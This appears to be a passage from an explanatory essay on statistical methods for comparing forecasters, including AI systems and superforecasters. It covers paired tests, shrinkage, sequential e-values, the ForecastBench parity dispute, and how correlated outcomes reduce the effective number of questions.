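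Bosse added the noise to the log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because moving from 94.5% to 99.5% is a much bigger change of mind than moving from 50% to 55%. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1, and at 0.5 the forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average. He compared each noisy forecaster with the perfect one, using log scores and a paired t-test.

With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. With 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one in about 8% of contests, and the forecaster with half as much noise beat it in about 24%. Those win rates imply average score differences of roughly 0.2 and 0.1 standard deviations. By the sample-size formula, detecting these differences with 80% power would take about 200 questions for the noisiest forecaster and about 790 for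 the one with half the noise.

The contests also made it unusually easy to tell the forecasters apart, because one forecaster in each was perfect. Two good forecasters with different weaknesses would have closer scores, and even if they were equally skilled, one would still finish ahead by chance.

AI systems can answer enough questions to avoid the problem of small samples. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write 1,499 questions in under a week and to resolve them about three months later. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.149 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini 0.155. Their separate 95% intervals overlapped for about two-thirds of their width, yet GPT-5 came out ahead in 99.1% of samples redrawn at random from the same questions. Pairing helped because both models had faced the same easy and hard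 questions. Two ways of using Gemini 3 Pro differed by more, 0.132 against 0.141, but on only 500 questions, and the better one came out ahead in 94.4% of samples. The paper calls that improvement significant, but it falls just short of the usual 95%.

### Likelihood ratios and shrinkage

A significance test assesses whether two forecasters differ, but someone deciding whom to believe has to lean towards one even when the test is inconclusive. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the same outcomes support one forecaster over the other. In the 70% and 60% example, each event that happens multiplies the ratio of the better forecaster's likelihood to the other's by 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, and each event that doesn't happen multiplies it by 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

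If 28 of 40 events happen, the expected number, the ratio is (7/6)²⁸ × (3/4)¹², or about 2.4. A reader who started with even odds would be 70% confident in the better forecaster. If only 24 events happen, the ratio favours the worse forecaster by 2.5 to 1, and a result at least that misleading occurs about 12% of the time.

The logarithm of this likelihood ratio takes about 140 questions, on average, to reach the equivalent of 20 to 1, far fewer than the 660 needed for the paired test. The likelihood ratio compares two exact hypotheses, a true probability of 70% and one of 60%. The paired test compares 70% with the possibility that the forecasters are equally good, which under the Brier score means a true probability of 65%. Because 65% is half as far from 70%, ruling it out takes about four times as many questions.

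The drawback is that the ratio can strongly favour one forecaster even when both are poor, and it is as sensitive to a single bad miss as the log score. It also measures support for the probabilities the forecasters stated, while a reader may care more about how well they will forecast next year.

Shrinkage addresses that second interest. It moves each person's average score towards the group's, on the grounds that an unusually good record usually owes something to luck. The estimate of a forecaster's true lead over the group is w times their observed lead, where

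w = τ² / (τ² + s²/n).

Here τ is the standard deviation of true skill among the forecasters, and s²/n is the variance that luck adds to an average over n questions. If τ is 0.01 on the Brier scale and s is 0.092, then w is about 0.32 with 40 questions, so a forecaster who beat the group by 0.03 has an estimated true lead of about 0.01. With 400 questions, w rises to 0.83, and the same observed lead gives an estimate of 0.025.

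An analyst can estimate τ², the variance in forecasters' skill, by subtracting the variance expected from luck from the variance of the observed averages. With few forecasters or few questions, that estimate is unreliable, so the result depends partly on the analyst's judgment about how much skill varies. Shrinkage makes that judgment explicit, whereas an analyst who takes the raw ranking at face value in effect assumes that luck played no part.

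### Checking after every outcome

Forecasting questions resolve one at a time, and people check the standings along the way. An ordinary significance test is valid only if the analyst fixes the number of questions in advance. Someone who tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of questions, and stops at the first significant result, will wrongly declare a winner about 19% of the time. If they keep testing indefinitely, they are certain to declare a false winner eventually.

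Choe and Ramdas solve this with confidence sequences and e-values. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each outcome. A 95% sequence has a 95% chance that every interval contains the true average difference up to that time. The reader can therefore stop at any point, even when the result looks most impressive. However, each interval is wider than an ordinary one based on the same number of questions.

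An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The likelihood ratio from the olympiad bet is an example. If Christiano's 8% was the true probability, the ratio in favour of Yudkowsky had an 8% chance of being 2 and a 92% chance of being 0.84/0.92, or about 0.91. Its average was exactly 1, like the return on a fair bet. Someone who keeps reinvesting in fair bets has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever multiplying their money by 20. An e-value that reaches 20 is therefore strong evidence against the hypothesis, even if the analyst checked after every bet, but the olympiad bet alone produced an e-value of only 2.

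In the 70% and 60% example, a suitable bet against equal skill multiplies the bettor's money by 1.077 when an event happens and by 0.857 when it doesn't. The bet is fair if the true probability is 65%, where the two forecasters tie. If the true probability is 70%, the money grows by about 0.56% per question, so reaching 20 times the starting amount typically takes about 530 questions. This assumes the bettor already knows the best stake. In practice they must learn it from the outcomes, which takes more questions.

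For the baseball forecasters, Choe and Ramdas ran one such bet in each direction and raised the threshold from 20 to 40 because there were two bets. Their method tests whether one forecaster was better on average over the period. Some earlier sequential tests could only rule out a hypothesis that few people would have believed, that one forecaster was at least as good as the other at every moment. The older Diebold–Mariano test, common in economics, also compares averages, but it relies on large samples and assumes that the score differences behave in a stable way over time.

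The main version of the new method requires a bounded score, so it works with the Brier score but not the log score. It also suits forecasts made one at a time, each after the previous outcome is known. Many AI questions stay open together for years, but an appendix extends the method to forecasts made well ahead of their outcomes.

### Professionals against bots

FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten AI bots. Each team's forecast on a yes/no question is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between the teams' log scores, so a positive number means the bots did better. On this scale, the forecaster who says 60% in the earlier example scores about 2.2 points lower per question than the one who says 70%.

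In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03 over 93 questions, and Metaculus reported a p-value of 0.00001, so the professionals were clearly ahead. In spring 2026, the bots averaged only −1.25 over 99 shared questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37 and a one-sided p-value of 0.247. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer average of −0.26, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935.

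The improvement since 2025 is far too large to be luck, but the change from spring to summer could easily be luck (p = 0.784). Neither 2026 result shows that the two teams are equally good. A p-value of 0.935 means that two equal teams would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 93.5% of the time, not that there is a 93.5% chance the teams are equal. Metaculus also warns that the spring result should not be confused with a tie.

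The spring interval is compatible with the professionals leading the bots by more than twice as much as the 70% forecaster leads the 60% forecaster. The interval implies that the score differences had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so detecting a true gap of 1.25 with 80% power would take about 1,650 questions. On the 63 yes/no questions alone, the bots' average of −2.51 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5 to 1 in favour of the professionals' probabilities, which is mild evidence. The bots did better on numeric questions.

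To support a claim of equality, an analyst has to choose in advance the largest gap that wouldn't matter, then show that the data rule out anything larger. The usual test requires a 90% confidence interval to lie within that margin. The spring interval, from about −4.3 to 1.8, would pass with a margin of 5 points and fail with a margin of 3. The summer result implies a wider interval, from about −5.6 to 5.0, which would narrowly fail even with a margin of 5. The summer result is therefore weaker evidence that the teams are equal, even though its average was closer to zero.

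The professionals beat the bots on 64% of the spring questions, which would happen only about one time in a hundred if each team were equally likely to win each question. But many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A win count ignores margins, so a forecaster could do well on it by being slightly better on most questions and badly wrong on the rest.

### Forecasters who answered different questions

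All of these comparisons require both forecasters to answer the same questions. If the 70% and 60% forecasters answered separate sets of equally difficult questions, the luck in their scores would no longer cancel, and each would need about 3,300 questions to reach 80% power, instead of 660 shared ones. If one set were harder than the other, their raw averages would not be comparable, however many questions they answered.

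Metaculus adjusts for question difficulty with peer scores, which compare a forecaster with the others who answered the same question. If three people give 80%, 60% and 40% to an event that happens, each is compared with the other two, and the person who said 80% gets the highest score.

1. Take the log score of each forecast: −0.22, −0.51 and −0.92.
2. For each person, subtract the average log score of the other two. For the first person, this is −0.22 − (−0.71) = 0.49.
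3. Multiply by 100. The three peer scores are 49, 6 and −55, which add up to zero.

Peer scores don't penalize a forecaster for choosing a hard question, because everyone else's log score drops on it too. But they depend on who else answered, so scores earned against different opponents aren't directly comparable. A score of 15 against casual users indicates less skill than a 15 against experts.

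Participants can also choose how many questions to answer. Metaculus ranks its bots by total peer score instead of average, because a bot that answers only a few questions may get a high average by luck. In spring 2026, one bot's average over 51 questions would have put it in the top five, but its total put it in 41st place. The rule makes it harder to rank highly by luck on a few questions, but it also penalises a good forecaster who answers selectively.

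ForecastBench, the running test of AI systems and people, has a harder comparison to make because its superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, before most of today's systems existed. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe a difficulty-adjusted Brier score for such comparisons in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Half the questions in each round come from prediction platforms, where a market price or crowd forecast already exists, and half are generated from data series such as share prices and interest rates.

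For a market question, the adjustment subtracts the squared error of the market's forecast from the forecaster's Brier score. Suppose the market forecast for an event is 90%, the forecaster's is 80%, and the event happens. The adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, so the forecaster did slightly worse than the market. On another question, the market forecast is 30%, the forecaster's is 40%, and the event happens. The forecaster's raw score is much worse, at 0.36, but the adjusted score is 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13, which is much better than the market.

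Data questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from everyone's scores. Its model treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's general skill, the question's difficulty and luck. Forecasters who answered several sets of questions make it possible to compare others who had no questions in common. For example, if the superforecasters beat model X by 0.03 on the 2024 questions, and a newer model Y beats X by 0.02 on later questions, the superforecasters' estimated lead over Y is 0.01.

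The uncertainty in both comparisons carries over to the estimate. The method also assumes that X forecasts equally well in both periods and that a hard question is equally hard for everyone. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the two could be compared only through intermediate models. Even so, the method is far better than ignoring difficulty. In the institute's simulations, rankings by the adjusted score correlated with the true rankings at 0.91, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

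### Picking a winner from hundreds

The leader of a large contest was probably lucky as well as skilled. If 173 bots were equally skilled, the best of them would be expected to finish about 2.7 standard errors above average, which would give a p-value below 0.01 if that bot were tested without accounting for the others. Testing each of 100 equally skilled forecasters against the average at the 5% level would produce about five significant results, about half of them favourable.

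In the spring FutureEval tournament, the top ten of 173 bots had average peer scores between 13.2 and 18.9. The standard deviation of those ten averages was about 2.1 points, which is less than the standard error of about 2.3 that luck alone would give a typical bot's average. By the shrinkage formula, the ten have no measurable difference in skill, so their estimated scores should be almost the same. Selecting only the top ten also narrows the spread, so the bots may still differ in skill, but their order is almost no evidence of which ones are better.

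The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for multiple tests, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Metaculus surveyed bot makers about 33 features of their systems and found four that were associated with better performance at p-values below 0.05. With 33 tests, the corrected threshold is 0.0015, and Metaculus concluded that it could not rule out false positives for any of the four.

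When there are hundreds of tests, the Bonferroni correction misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is no greater than 0.05 × k/m, and declares the first k results significant.

When a second set of questions is available, a cleaner remedy is to select forecasters on one set and compare them on the other. Metaculus chose its ten-bot team using questions that the professionals did not answer, then compared the teams on questions that both had answered, so the bots' luck in qualifying could not carry over into the comparison.

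### The parity dispute on ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The leading system came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company. A test of whether it differed from the superforecasters gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41. The values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

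The institute listed its reasons for caution, including heavily overlapping confidence intervals and a human baseline from 2024. It described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI systems being ahead. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, repeated the claim and explained that parity meant "statistically indistinguishable". But parity is a different claim from statistical indistinguishability, because a small enough sample makes almost any two forecasters indistinguishable.

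Eight days later, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that a continuously improving set of AI systems was being compared with human forecasts from a single point in time. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas the company's forecasters normally work in teams and revise theirs. It also argued that many "market" questions could be answered from sports or climate records, and that AI systems might be copying the market prices in their prompts. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

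Good Judgment has a commercial interest in whether AI matches superforecasters, but its main objection is sound. More AI forecasts will narrow the statistical uncertainty about the AI's accuracy without showing how well superforecasters would do today. The parity claim is best read as comparing AI with what skilled people did in one sitting in 2024.

The company's preferred evidence comes from a small sample. The company cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system matched the market, and adds that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. The Federal Reserve makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covered little more than a dozen outcomes.

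In August, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, against the market price. It redrew each entry's questions at random 2,000 times to estimate the role of luck. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better. The test was demanding because the benchmark was the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later than the price in the prompts. An entry that copied the older price would have scored about 0.008 worse than the benchmark.

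Without the correction, only two entries beat the market by a statistically significant margin. Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters by 0.0173 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had named them before the analysis. That is a good defence for the superforecasters, whose reputation predates ForecastBench, but a weaker one for Cassi's system, which attracted attention in July because it led the leaderboard on many of the same questions.

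The August figures for market questions are also weak evidence about parity. The superforecasters' market score comes from just 57 resolved questions and counts for half of their overall result. If the errors in the two scores are independent, Cassi's lead of 0.005 has a 95% interval from about −0.020 to 0.029. At the low end, the superforecasters would lead by 0.020, as much as they led GPT-4.5 overall in 2025, when the institute still ranked them clearly first. The evidence on data questions is stronger because the superforecasters have 521 resolved ones, and 17 AI submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard in July.

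Some of the suspected unfairness turned out to be small. Dominus found that adjusting for the different mix of market questions changed the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, so the AI systems were not the only ones with that advantage.

The published scores can also mislead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported in April that the superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. It fell because ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all its questions back into the adjusted score before converting it to the index, and that average had risen by 37%.

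The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026. Shared questions would allow a paired comparison without connecting forecasters through intermediate models. If the two sides differ by as little as the FutureEval teams did in spring, the difference would probably not be statistically significant even with several hundred shared questions. A claim of parity would then depend on how large a gap the institute counted as negligible and whether it had set that threshold beforehand.

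## When many outcomes share one cause

Telling a forecaster who correctly says 70% from one who says 60% would take 660 questions if the outcomes were independent. More are needed when questions share a cause, and how many more depends on how many questions share it and how strongly it correlates their outcomes.

### How AI questions hang together

One survey includes most of the common links between forecasting questions. AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress during 2025. Five questions concerned benchmarks, four concerned OpenAI's ratings of the dangers of its own models, and the other two covered revenue and public opinion. Epoch AI notes in a review of the results that scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together across models, perhaps because they all reflect a single underlying capability.

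A single release can also move several scores on the same day. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, from 55% to 71.7%, and the best result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, from 2% to 24%, so anyone who had forecast slow progress on both was wrong twice because of one model.

Other questions overlap because of how they are written. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) asks for the best score as of several dates. The record cannot fall, so each later answer must be at least as high as the first. Questions about different thresholds also overlap, since a score above 80% is also above 70%.

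OpenAI's own judgment settled all four questions about its risk ratings. If the company had been reluctant to report rising dangers, as some respondents seem to have expected, all four answers would have been more likely to be "no". Changes to OpenAI's policy could also void questions. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks, which left the question about persuasion without an answer, and a broader revision could have voided all four.

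Even questions on different subjects may share a cause. Paleka and colleagues give the example of the 2024 US presidential election, which affected many political and economic questions about 2025. They add that an event such as the COVID-19 pandemic affects nearly every question about the real world. Dividing questions into clusters therefore captures the main dependence between them, but usually not all of it.

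### Which correlation matters

A comparison of two forecasters averages their score differences, so the correlation that affects it is the one between those differences. For yes/no questions, this correlation follows directly from the outcomes. If one forecaster says p, the other says q, and the outcome y is 1 or 0, the difference between their Brier scores is

(p − y)² − (q − y)² = p² − q² − 2(p − q)y.

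Only the last term depends on the outcome. If two questions' outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 and the first forecaster gave the higher probability on both, the score differences also have a correlation of 0.5. If that forecaster gave the higher probability on one question and the lower on the other, the score differences have a correlation of −0.5, and luck on one question tends to cancel luck on the other. If both forecasters gave the same probability on a question, their score difference on it is zero whatever happens. The log score behaves the same way, because the difference in log scores is also linear in y.

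Two forecasters who expect the same overall pace of progress but disagree about which benchmarks will rise fastest are therefore easier to compare than the raw correlation suggests. An optimist and a sceptic about the pace itself are harder to compare, because the optimist's forecasts are higher on every question and the effects of the shared cause don't cancel. Most disputes between AI forecasters are about the pace. *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), makes the equivalent point about regressions, where the correlation that matters is between the observations' contributions to the estimate, which can differ from the correlation between the raw errors.

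Adding more forecasters does not solve this problem. If everyone in the AI Digest survey answered all ten questions that resolved, the survey produced 4,210 scores, but from only ten outcomes. Averaging over more people gives a more precise estimate of what a group believed, but it does not remove the luck in the outcomes, because everyone in the group shares it. The same applies across separate projects. *AI forecasting two years in* compares forecasts of two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, from a commissioned group, the Metaculus crowd and the participants in the 2022 tournament. If all three groups miss in the same direction on the same result, their errors reflect a single surprise.

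An analyst who wants to use every individual score can allow for both kinds of dependence with two-way clustering. This method adds the variance calculated with scores grouped by question to the variance calculated with scores grouped by person, then subtracts the variance calculated without grouping, which the sum counts twice.

### The design effect

Suppose a cluster contains m questions. Each score difference has variance s², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to rs²:

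variance of the total = ms² + m(m − 1)rs² = ms²[1 + (m − 1)r].

With independent questions the variance would be ms², so correlation multiplies it by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

This factor stays the same when we average over several independent clusters of equal size. Dividing the number of questions by the factor gives the effective number of questions, which is how many independent questions would carry as much information.

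The correlation r is also the share of the variance that comes from the common cause. It equals 0.5 when the common cause contributes as much variance as everything specific to the individual question. At that value, 40 questions in 5 clusters of 8 have a design effect of 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, and the effective number of questions is 40/4.5, or about 9. The standard error is √4.5, or about 2.1, times as large as for independent questions.

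| Correlation r | Design effect, clusters of 8 | Effective number, 5 clusters of 8 | Effective number, 5 clusters of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 24 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 17 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

The last column shows that writing more questions about the same causes adds little information. With r = 0.5, having ten times as many questions adds the equivalent of one independent question. A cluster can never be worth more than 1/r independent questions, however many it holds, so five clusters with r = 0.5 are worth at most ten. Even small correlations matter a lot when clusters are large. With r = 0.1, 400 questions are worth only 45 independent ones.

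Forty independent questions give a 79% chance of detecting the difference between a forecaster who correctly says 70% and one who says 30%, but with a design effect of 4.5, that chance falls to about 25%. Detecting the difference between forecasts of 70% and 60% would take nearly 3,000 questions in clusters of eight.

Unequal cluster sizes reduce the effective number of questions further. For the plain average, the average cluster size m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the number of questions. Suppose 20 of 40 questions depend on progress in language models and the other 20 are independent of them and of each other. There are 21 clusters, but m is (400 + 20)/40 = 10.5, so the design effect is 5.75 and the effective number is only 7. Averaging within each cluster first, then across the 21 clusters, raises the effective number to about 21. It also changes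 what the score measures, because the 20 language-model questions together then count as much as any one of the other questions. That is probably the better measure for a reader who wants to know whose judgment will carry over to new developments.

### Standard errors from whole clusters

The formula requires a value for r, which an analyst rarely knows. Cluster-robust standard errors avoid the need for one by treating each cluster as a single observation. When the clusters are of equal size and the estimate is a simple average, the standard error is the standard deviation of the clusters' average score differences divided by the square root of the number of clusters. This method allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster but assumes that the clusters are independent of one another.

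Suppose Ada leads Ben on 40 new questions in five clusters of eight. Her average leads in the clusters are 0.12, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 Brier points, so her overall lead is 0.056. The 40 individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.06. An analyst who ignores the clusters gets a standard error of 0.0095 and a t statistic of 5.9. Treating each cluster average as one observation gives a standard deviation of 0.042, a standard error of 0.019 and a t statistic of 3.0.

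Five cluster averages give a poor estimate of their own spread, so a test statistic of 3.0 is weaker evidence than it would be with many clusters. With five clusters and the ordinary threshold of 1.96, two equally good forecasters will appear to differ about 12% of the time instead of 5%. Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of clusters, corrects this if the cluster averages are normally distributed with equal variances. It raises the threshold to 2.78 and gives Ada's lead a p-value of 0.041, compared with 0.003 under the normal distribution.

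Real clusters are seldom so regular. MacKinnon and colleagues reject the idea of a safe minimum number of clusters. They report that the t distribution is fairly reliable with 20 clusters in favourable cases but can fail with 200 or more in unfavourable ones. Their worst case is a sample with half its observations in one cluster. In a simulation of that case with 201 clusters, the test produced a false positive nearly half the time. Studies of American company law face this problem because about half of all US incorporations are in Delaware, and it could easily arise in a tournament where half the questions depend on language models.

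The cluster bootstrap, a common alternative, resamples the data many times to see how much the result varies. Each new sample draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, until it has as many clusters as the original. Some comparisons of AI forecasters resample single questions instead, which treats the questions as independent.

With five clusters, the bootstrap has few distinct samples to draw, and a given cluster is missing from about a third of the samples drawn. Ada leads in all five clusters, so she comes out ahead in 100% of the bootstrap samples. Yet if two equally good forecasters each had an even chance of winning each cluster, one of them would win all five about one time in sixteen.

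A simpler check is to leave out one cluster at a time. Ada's lead falls to 0.04 without her best cluster and rises to 0.068 without her worst, so no single cluster accounts for the lead. This check cannot show how a sixth cluster would have turned out.

### What five clusters can prove

A sign-flip test assumes that Ada and Ben are equally good and that luck is symmetric, so each cluster's average lead could just as easily have gone to the other forecaster by the same amount. The analyst reverses the signs of the five averages in every possible combination and recalculates the overall lead each time. The p-value is the share of combinations that give a lead at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

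The signs of five cluster averages can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways. Only the real pattern and its mirror image, in which Ben wins every cluster, are as extreme as Ada's result, so the p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. This is the lowest p-value a two-sided sign-flip test can give with five clusters, so the test cannot reach the 5% level however many questions each cluster holds. With six clusters it can reach 2/64, or 0.031, but only if all six favour the same forecaster. The t-test gave a lower p-value, 0.041, because it assumes a normal distribution, which five averages are too few to check.

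*Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) points out that the sign-flip test also requires an assumption when the number of clusters is fixed, namely that errors are symmetric around zero. Forecasts of rare events badly violate this assumption. Suppose one forecaster says 0.4%, another says 3%, and the true probability is 1.7%, which makes their expected Brier scores equal. With six independent questions, there is about a 90% chance that none of the events happens. The lower forecaster then scores slightly better on all six, which is enough for a significant difference at the 5% level, so the test's actual false-positive rate is about 90%.

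Economists with few clusters often use the wild cluster bootstrap. It works as follows:

1. Assume that the two forecasters are equally good.
2. Multiply all the score differences in each cluster by one random weight, usually +1 or −1.
3. Recalculate the t statistic, using the cluster-robust standard error.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one.

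MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap as a routine check on regressions, where it often performs much better than the standard formulas. But for a simple average over equal clusters, using weights of +1 and −1 is the same as flipping signs, so Ada's p-value is again 0.0625.

Webb (2014), in *Reworking Wild Bootstrap Based Inference for Clustered Errors*, found in simulations that existing bootstrap methods performed poorly with fewer than eleven clusters. He proposed drawing the weights from six values instead of two, which gives 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations for five clusters. This removes the 0.0625 floor on the p-value and improved reliability in his simulations. The evidence still consists of five cluster averages, so a p-value of 0.04 from this method deserves little more confidence than one of 0.06.

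### Putting the shared cause into a model

A hierarchical model describes the dependence instead of working around it. In its simplest form,

score difference = μ + a + e,

where μ is one forecaster's true average lead, a is a random amount common to every question in a cluster, and e is a random amount peculiar to the question. The correlation r is the variance of a divided by the combined variance of a and e. The model gives large clusters less weight per question automatically, and it lets the analyst bring in outside knowledge about r.

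That knowledge can narrow the interval considerably. The five cluster averages alone give a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.108 for Ada's lead. An analyst who is certain that r is 0.5 and that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.06 gets an interval of 0.017 to 0.095. The extra precision comes entirely from those assumptions. If the analyst starts with only a vague idea of r, five clusters are too few to improve it much, and the interval will depend heavily on the prior distribution they chose.

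The simple model also assumes that a common cause moves every question in a cluster equally. The o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score twelvefold but the best SWE-bench Verified score by less than a third. MacKinnon and colleagues call the equal-effects model "almost certainly too simple" and describe a version in which each observation has its own sensitivity to the shared shock. A few dozen questions are too few to estimate that many sensitivities reliably. Hierarchical models are most useful when r can be estimated from other data, such as several past years of benchmark results.

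### Fixing the clusters before the results

All these methods take the clusters as given, so an analyst who defines them after seeing the results has some freedom to choose the conclusion. Splitting Ada's five clusters of eight into ten clusters of four would raise the apparent effective number from 9 to 16 without adding any outcomes.

Clustering too finely leaves out real dependence and produces false positives, while clustering too coarsely wastes information and leaves too few clusters for reliable standard errors. MacKinnon and colleagues discuss two rules of thumb, which are to use the coarsest feasible clustering or to use whichever clustering gives the largest standard error. The second is safer when there are few clusters, because a coarse clustering can then give a standard error that is much too small.

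Researchers can use statistical tests to look for the right grouping, but choosing clusters this way brings back some of the false positives, because the tests sometimes miss real dependence. *A Modified Randomization Test for the Level of Clustering* (2021) advises researchers to report the test alongside their original results, whatever the outcome, and not to use it to choose the clusters.

Someone who has not seen the forecasts can group the questions on the day they open, by writing down the development most likely to decide each one and putting questions with the same entry together. If it is unclear whether two questions belong together, it helps to ask whether learning one answer would greatly change the probability of the other. When a question belongs in two groups, merging them is the cautious choice. OpenAI's cybersecurity rating, for example, depends both on what its models can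 do and on how the company rates them. The written record can also include a coarser grouping and an assumed value of r, so that the published analysis shows the result under each.

In the 2022 tournament, the choice of how to group questions matters a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute describes its 38 resolved questions under six topics: bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, AI benchmarks and other indicators of AI progress. If the topics were equal in size and independent, with a correlation of r = 0.5 within each, the 38 questions would provide about as much information as ten independent ones. Merging the two AI topics and the two climate topics leaves four clusters, too few for a sign-flip test to reach significance at the 5% level.

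The most effective way to add evidence is to add questions whose outcomes have different causes. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, and moving the forecast dates as well as the outcome dates. Otherwise a single event, such as an election, can still affect every period. For AI, one-year forecasts made in 2022, 2024 and 2026 would come close to three independent clusters. Tripling the number of questions from 2022 would mostly test the same expectations about language models again.

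### Four AI outcomes from the 2022 tournament

The conclusion we draw from the tournament's AI results depends on how we treat the correlation between outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group gave to the actual outcome on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge), QuALITY (reading long texts) and the Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio in favour of experts |
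|---|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| All four, if independent | 0.0031% | 0.20% | 65 |

Multiplying the probabilities as if the outcomes were independent gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts. A reader who started at even odds would end up more than 98% confident in the experts' view of AI progress.

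If a single cause, rapid improvement in language models, drove all four results, then in the extreme case any world in which AI won olympiad gold would also contain the other three. Each group's probability for the whole set would then equal its probability for the gold, and the ratio would be 3.7 to 1. If the four results instead count as one question of typical difficulty, the ratio lies between the lowest and highest in the table, roughly 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The same reader would then be 67% to 80% confident in the experts.

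The four outcomes were probably strongly but not perfectly correlated, since Olympiad problems require full proofs, which none of the three benchmarks tests. As a rough adjustment, a correlation of 0.5 among four questions gives a design effect of 2.5, and dividing the logarithm of 65 by 2.5 reduces the ratio from 65 to 1 to about 5 to 1. That is modest evidence in favor of the experts on the speed of AI progress. It is much weaker evidence about their views on catastrophe, and on the climate questions the same tendency to expect fast progress made the experts less accurate than the superforecasters.

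Even these adjusted ratios assume that both groups expected the same degree of dependence among the four outcomes, which nobody can check because the tournament collected no joint forecasts. If the superforecasters had expected all four results to occur together or not at all, while the experts had thought them independent, the superforecasters would have given the combined result a probability of 2.3% and the experts 0.20%, so the outcomes would favour the superforecasters by 11 to 1. If those beliefs were reversed, the outcomes would favour the experts by about 2,800 to 1. The groups' separate probabilities for the four outcomes are compatible with either case.

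The percentages are also group figures, and multiplying group figures can badly misrepresent the members. If nine of ten forecasters give each of four results a 1% chance and the tenth gives each 80%, the group average is 8.9% per result, which multiplies to 0.006%. But if each forecaster treats the results as independent, the average of their individual probabilities that all four occur is 4.1%, almost entirely because of the tenth forecaster. A likelihood ratio between two group figures is therefore poor evidence about any particular superforecaster or expert.

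### Asking for joint forecasts

The direct remedy is to ask forecasters how likely each combination of outcomes is. Suppose a forecaster gives two events a 20% chance each and an 18% chance of both happening. That leaves a 2% chance that only the first happens, 2% that only the second does, and 78% that neither does. The joint log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the combination that occurs.

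| What happens | Joint probability | Joint log score | Sum of separate log scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both events | 18% | −1.71 | −3.22 |
| Only the first | 2% | −3.91 | −1.83 |
| Only the second | 2% | −3.91 | −1.83 |
| Neither event | 78% | −0.25 | −0.45 |

When both events happen, separate scoring penalizes the forecaster twice for one surprise. Joint scoring penalizes the surprise once and adds very little for the second event, which the forecaster thought 90% likely given the first. But it penalizes the forecaster heavily if only one event happens. Joint scoring improves the forecaster's expected score by 0.34 per pair if their view of the dependence is right, and worsens it by 0.48 if the events are independent.

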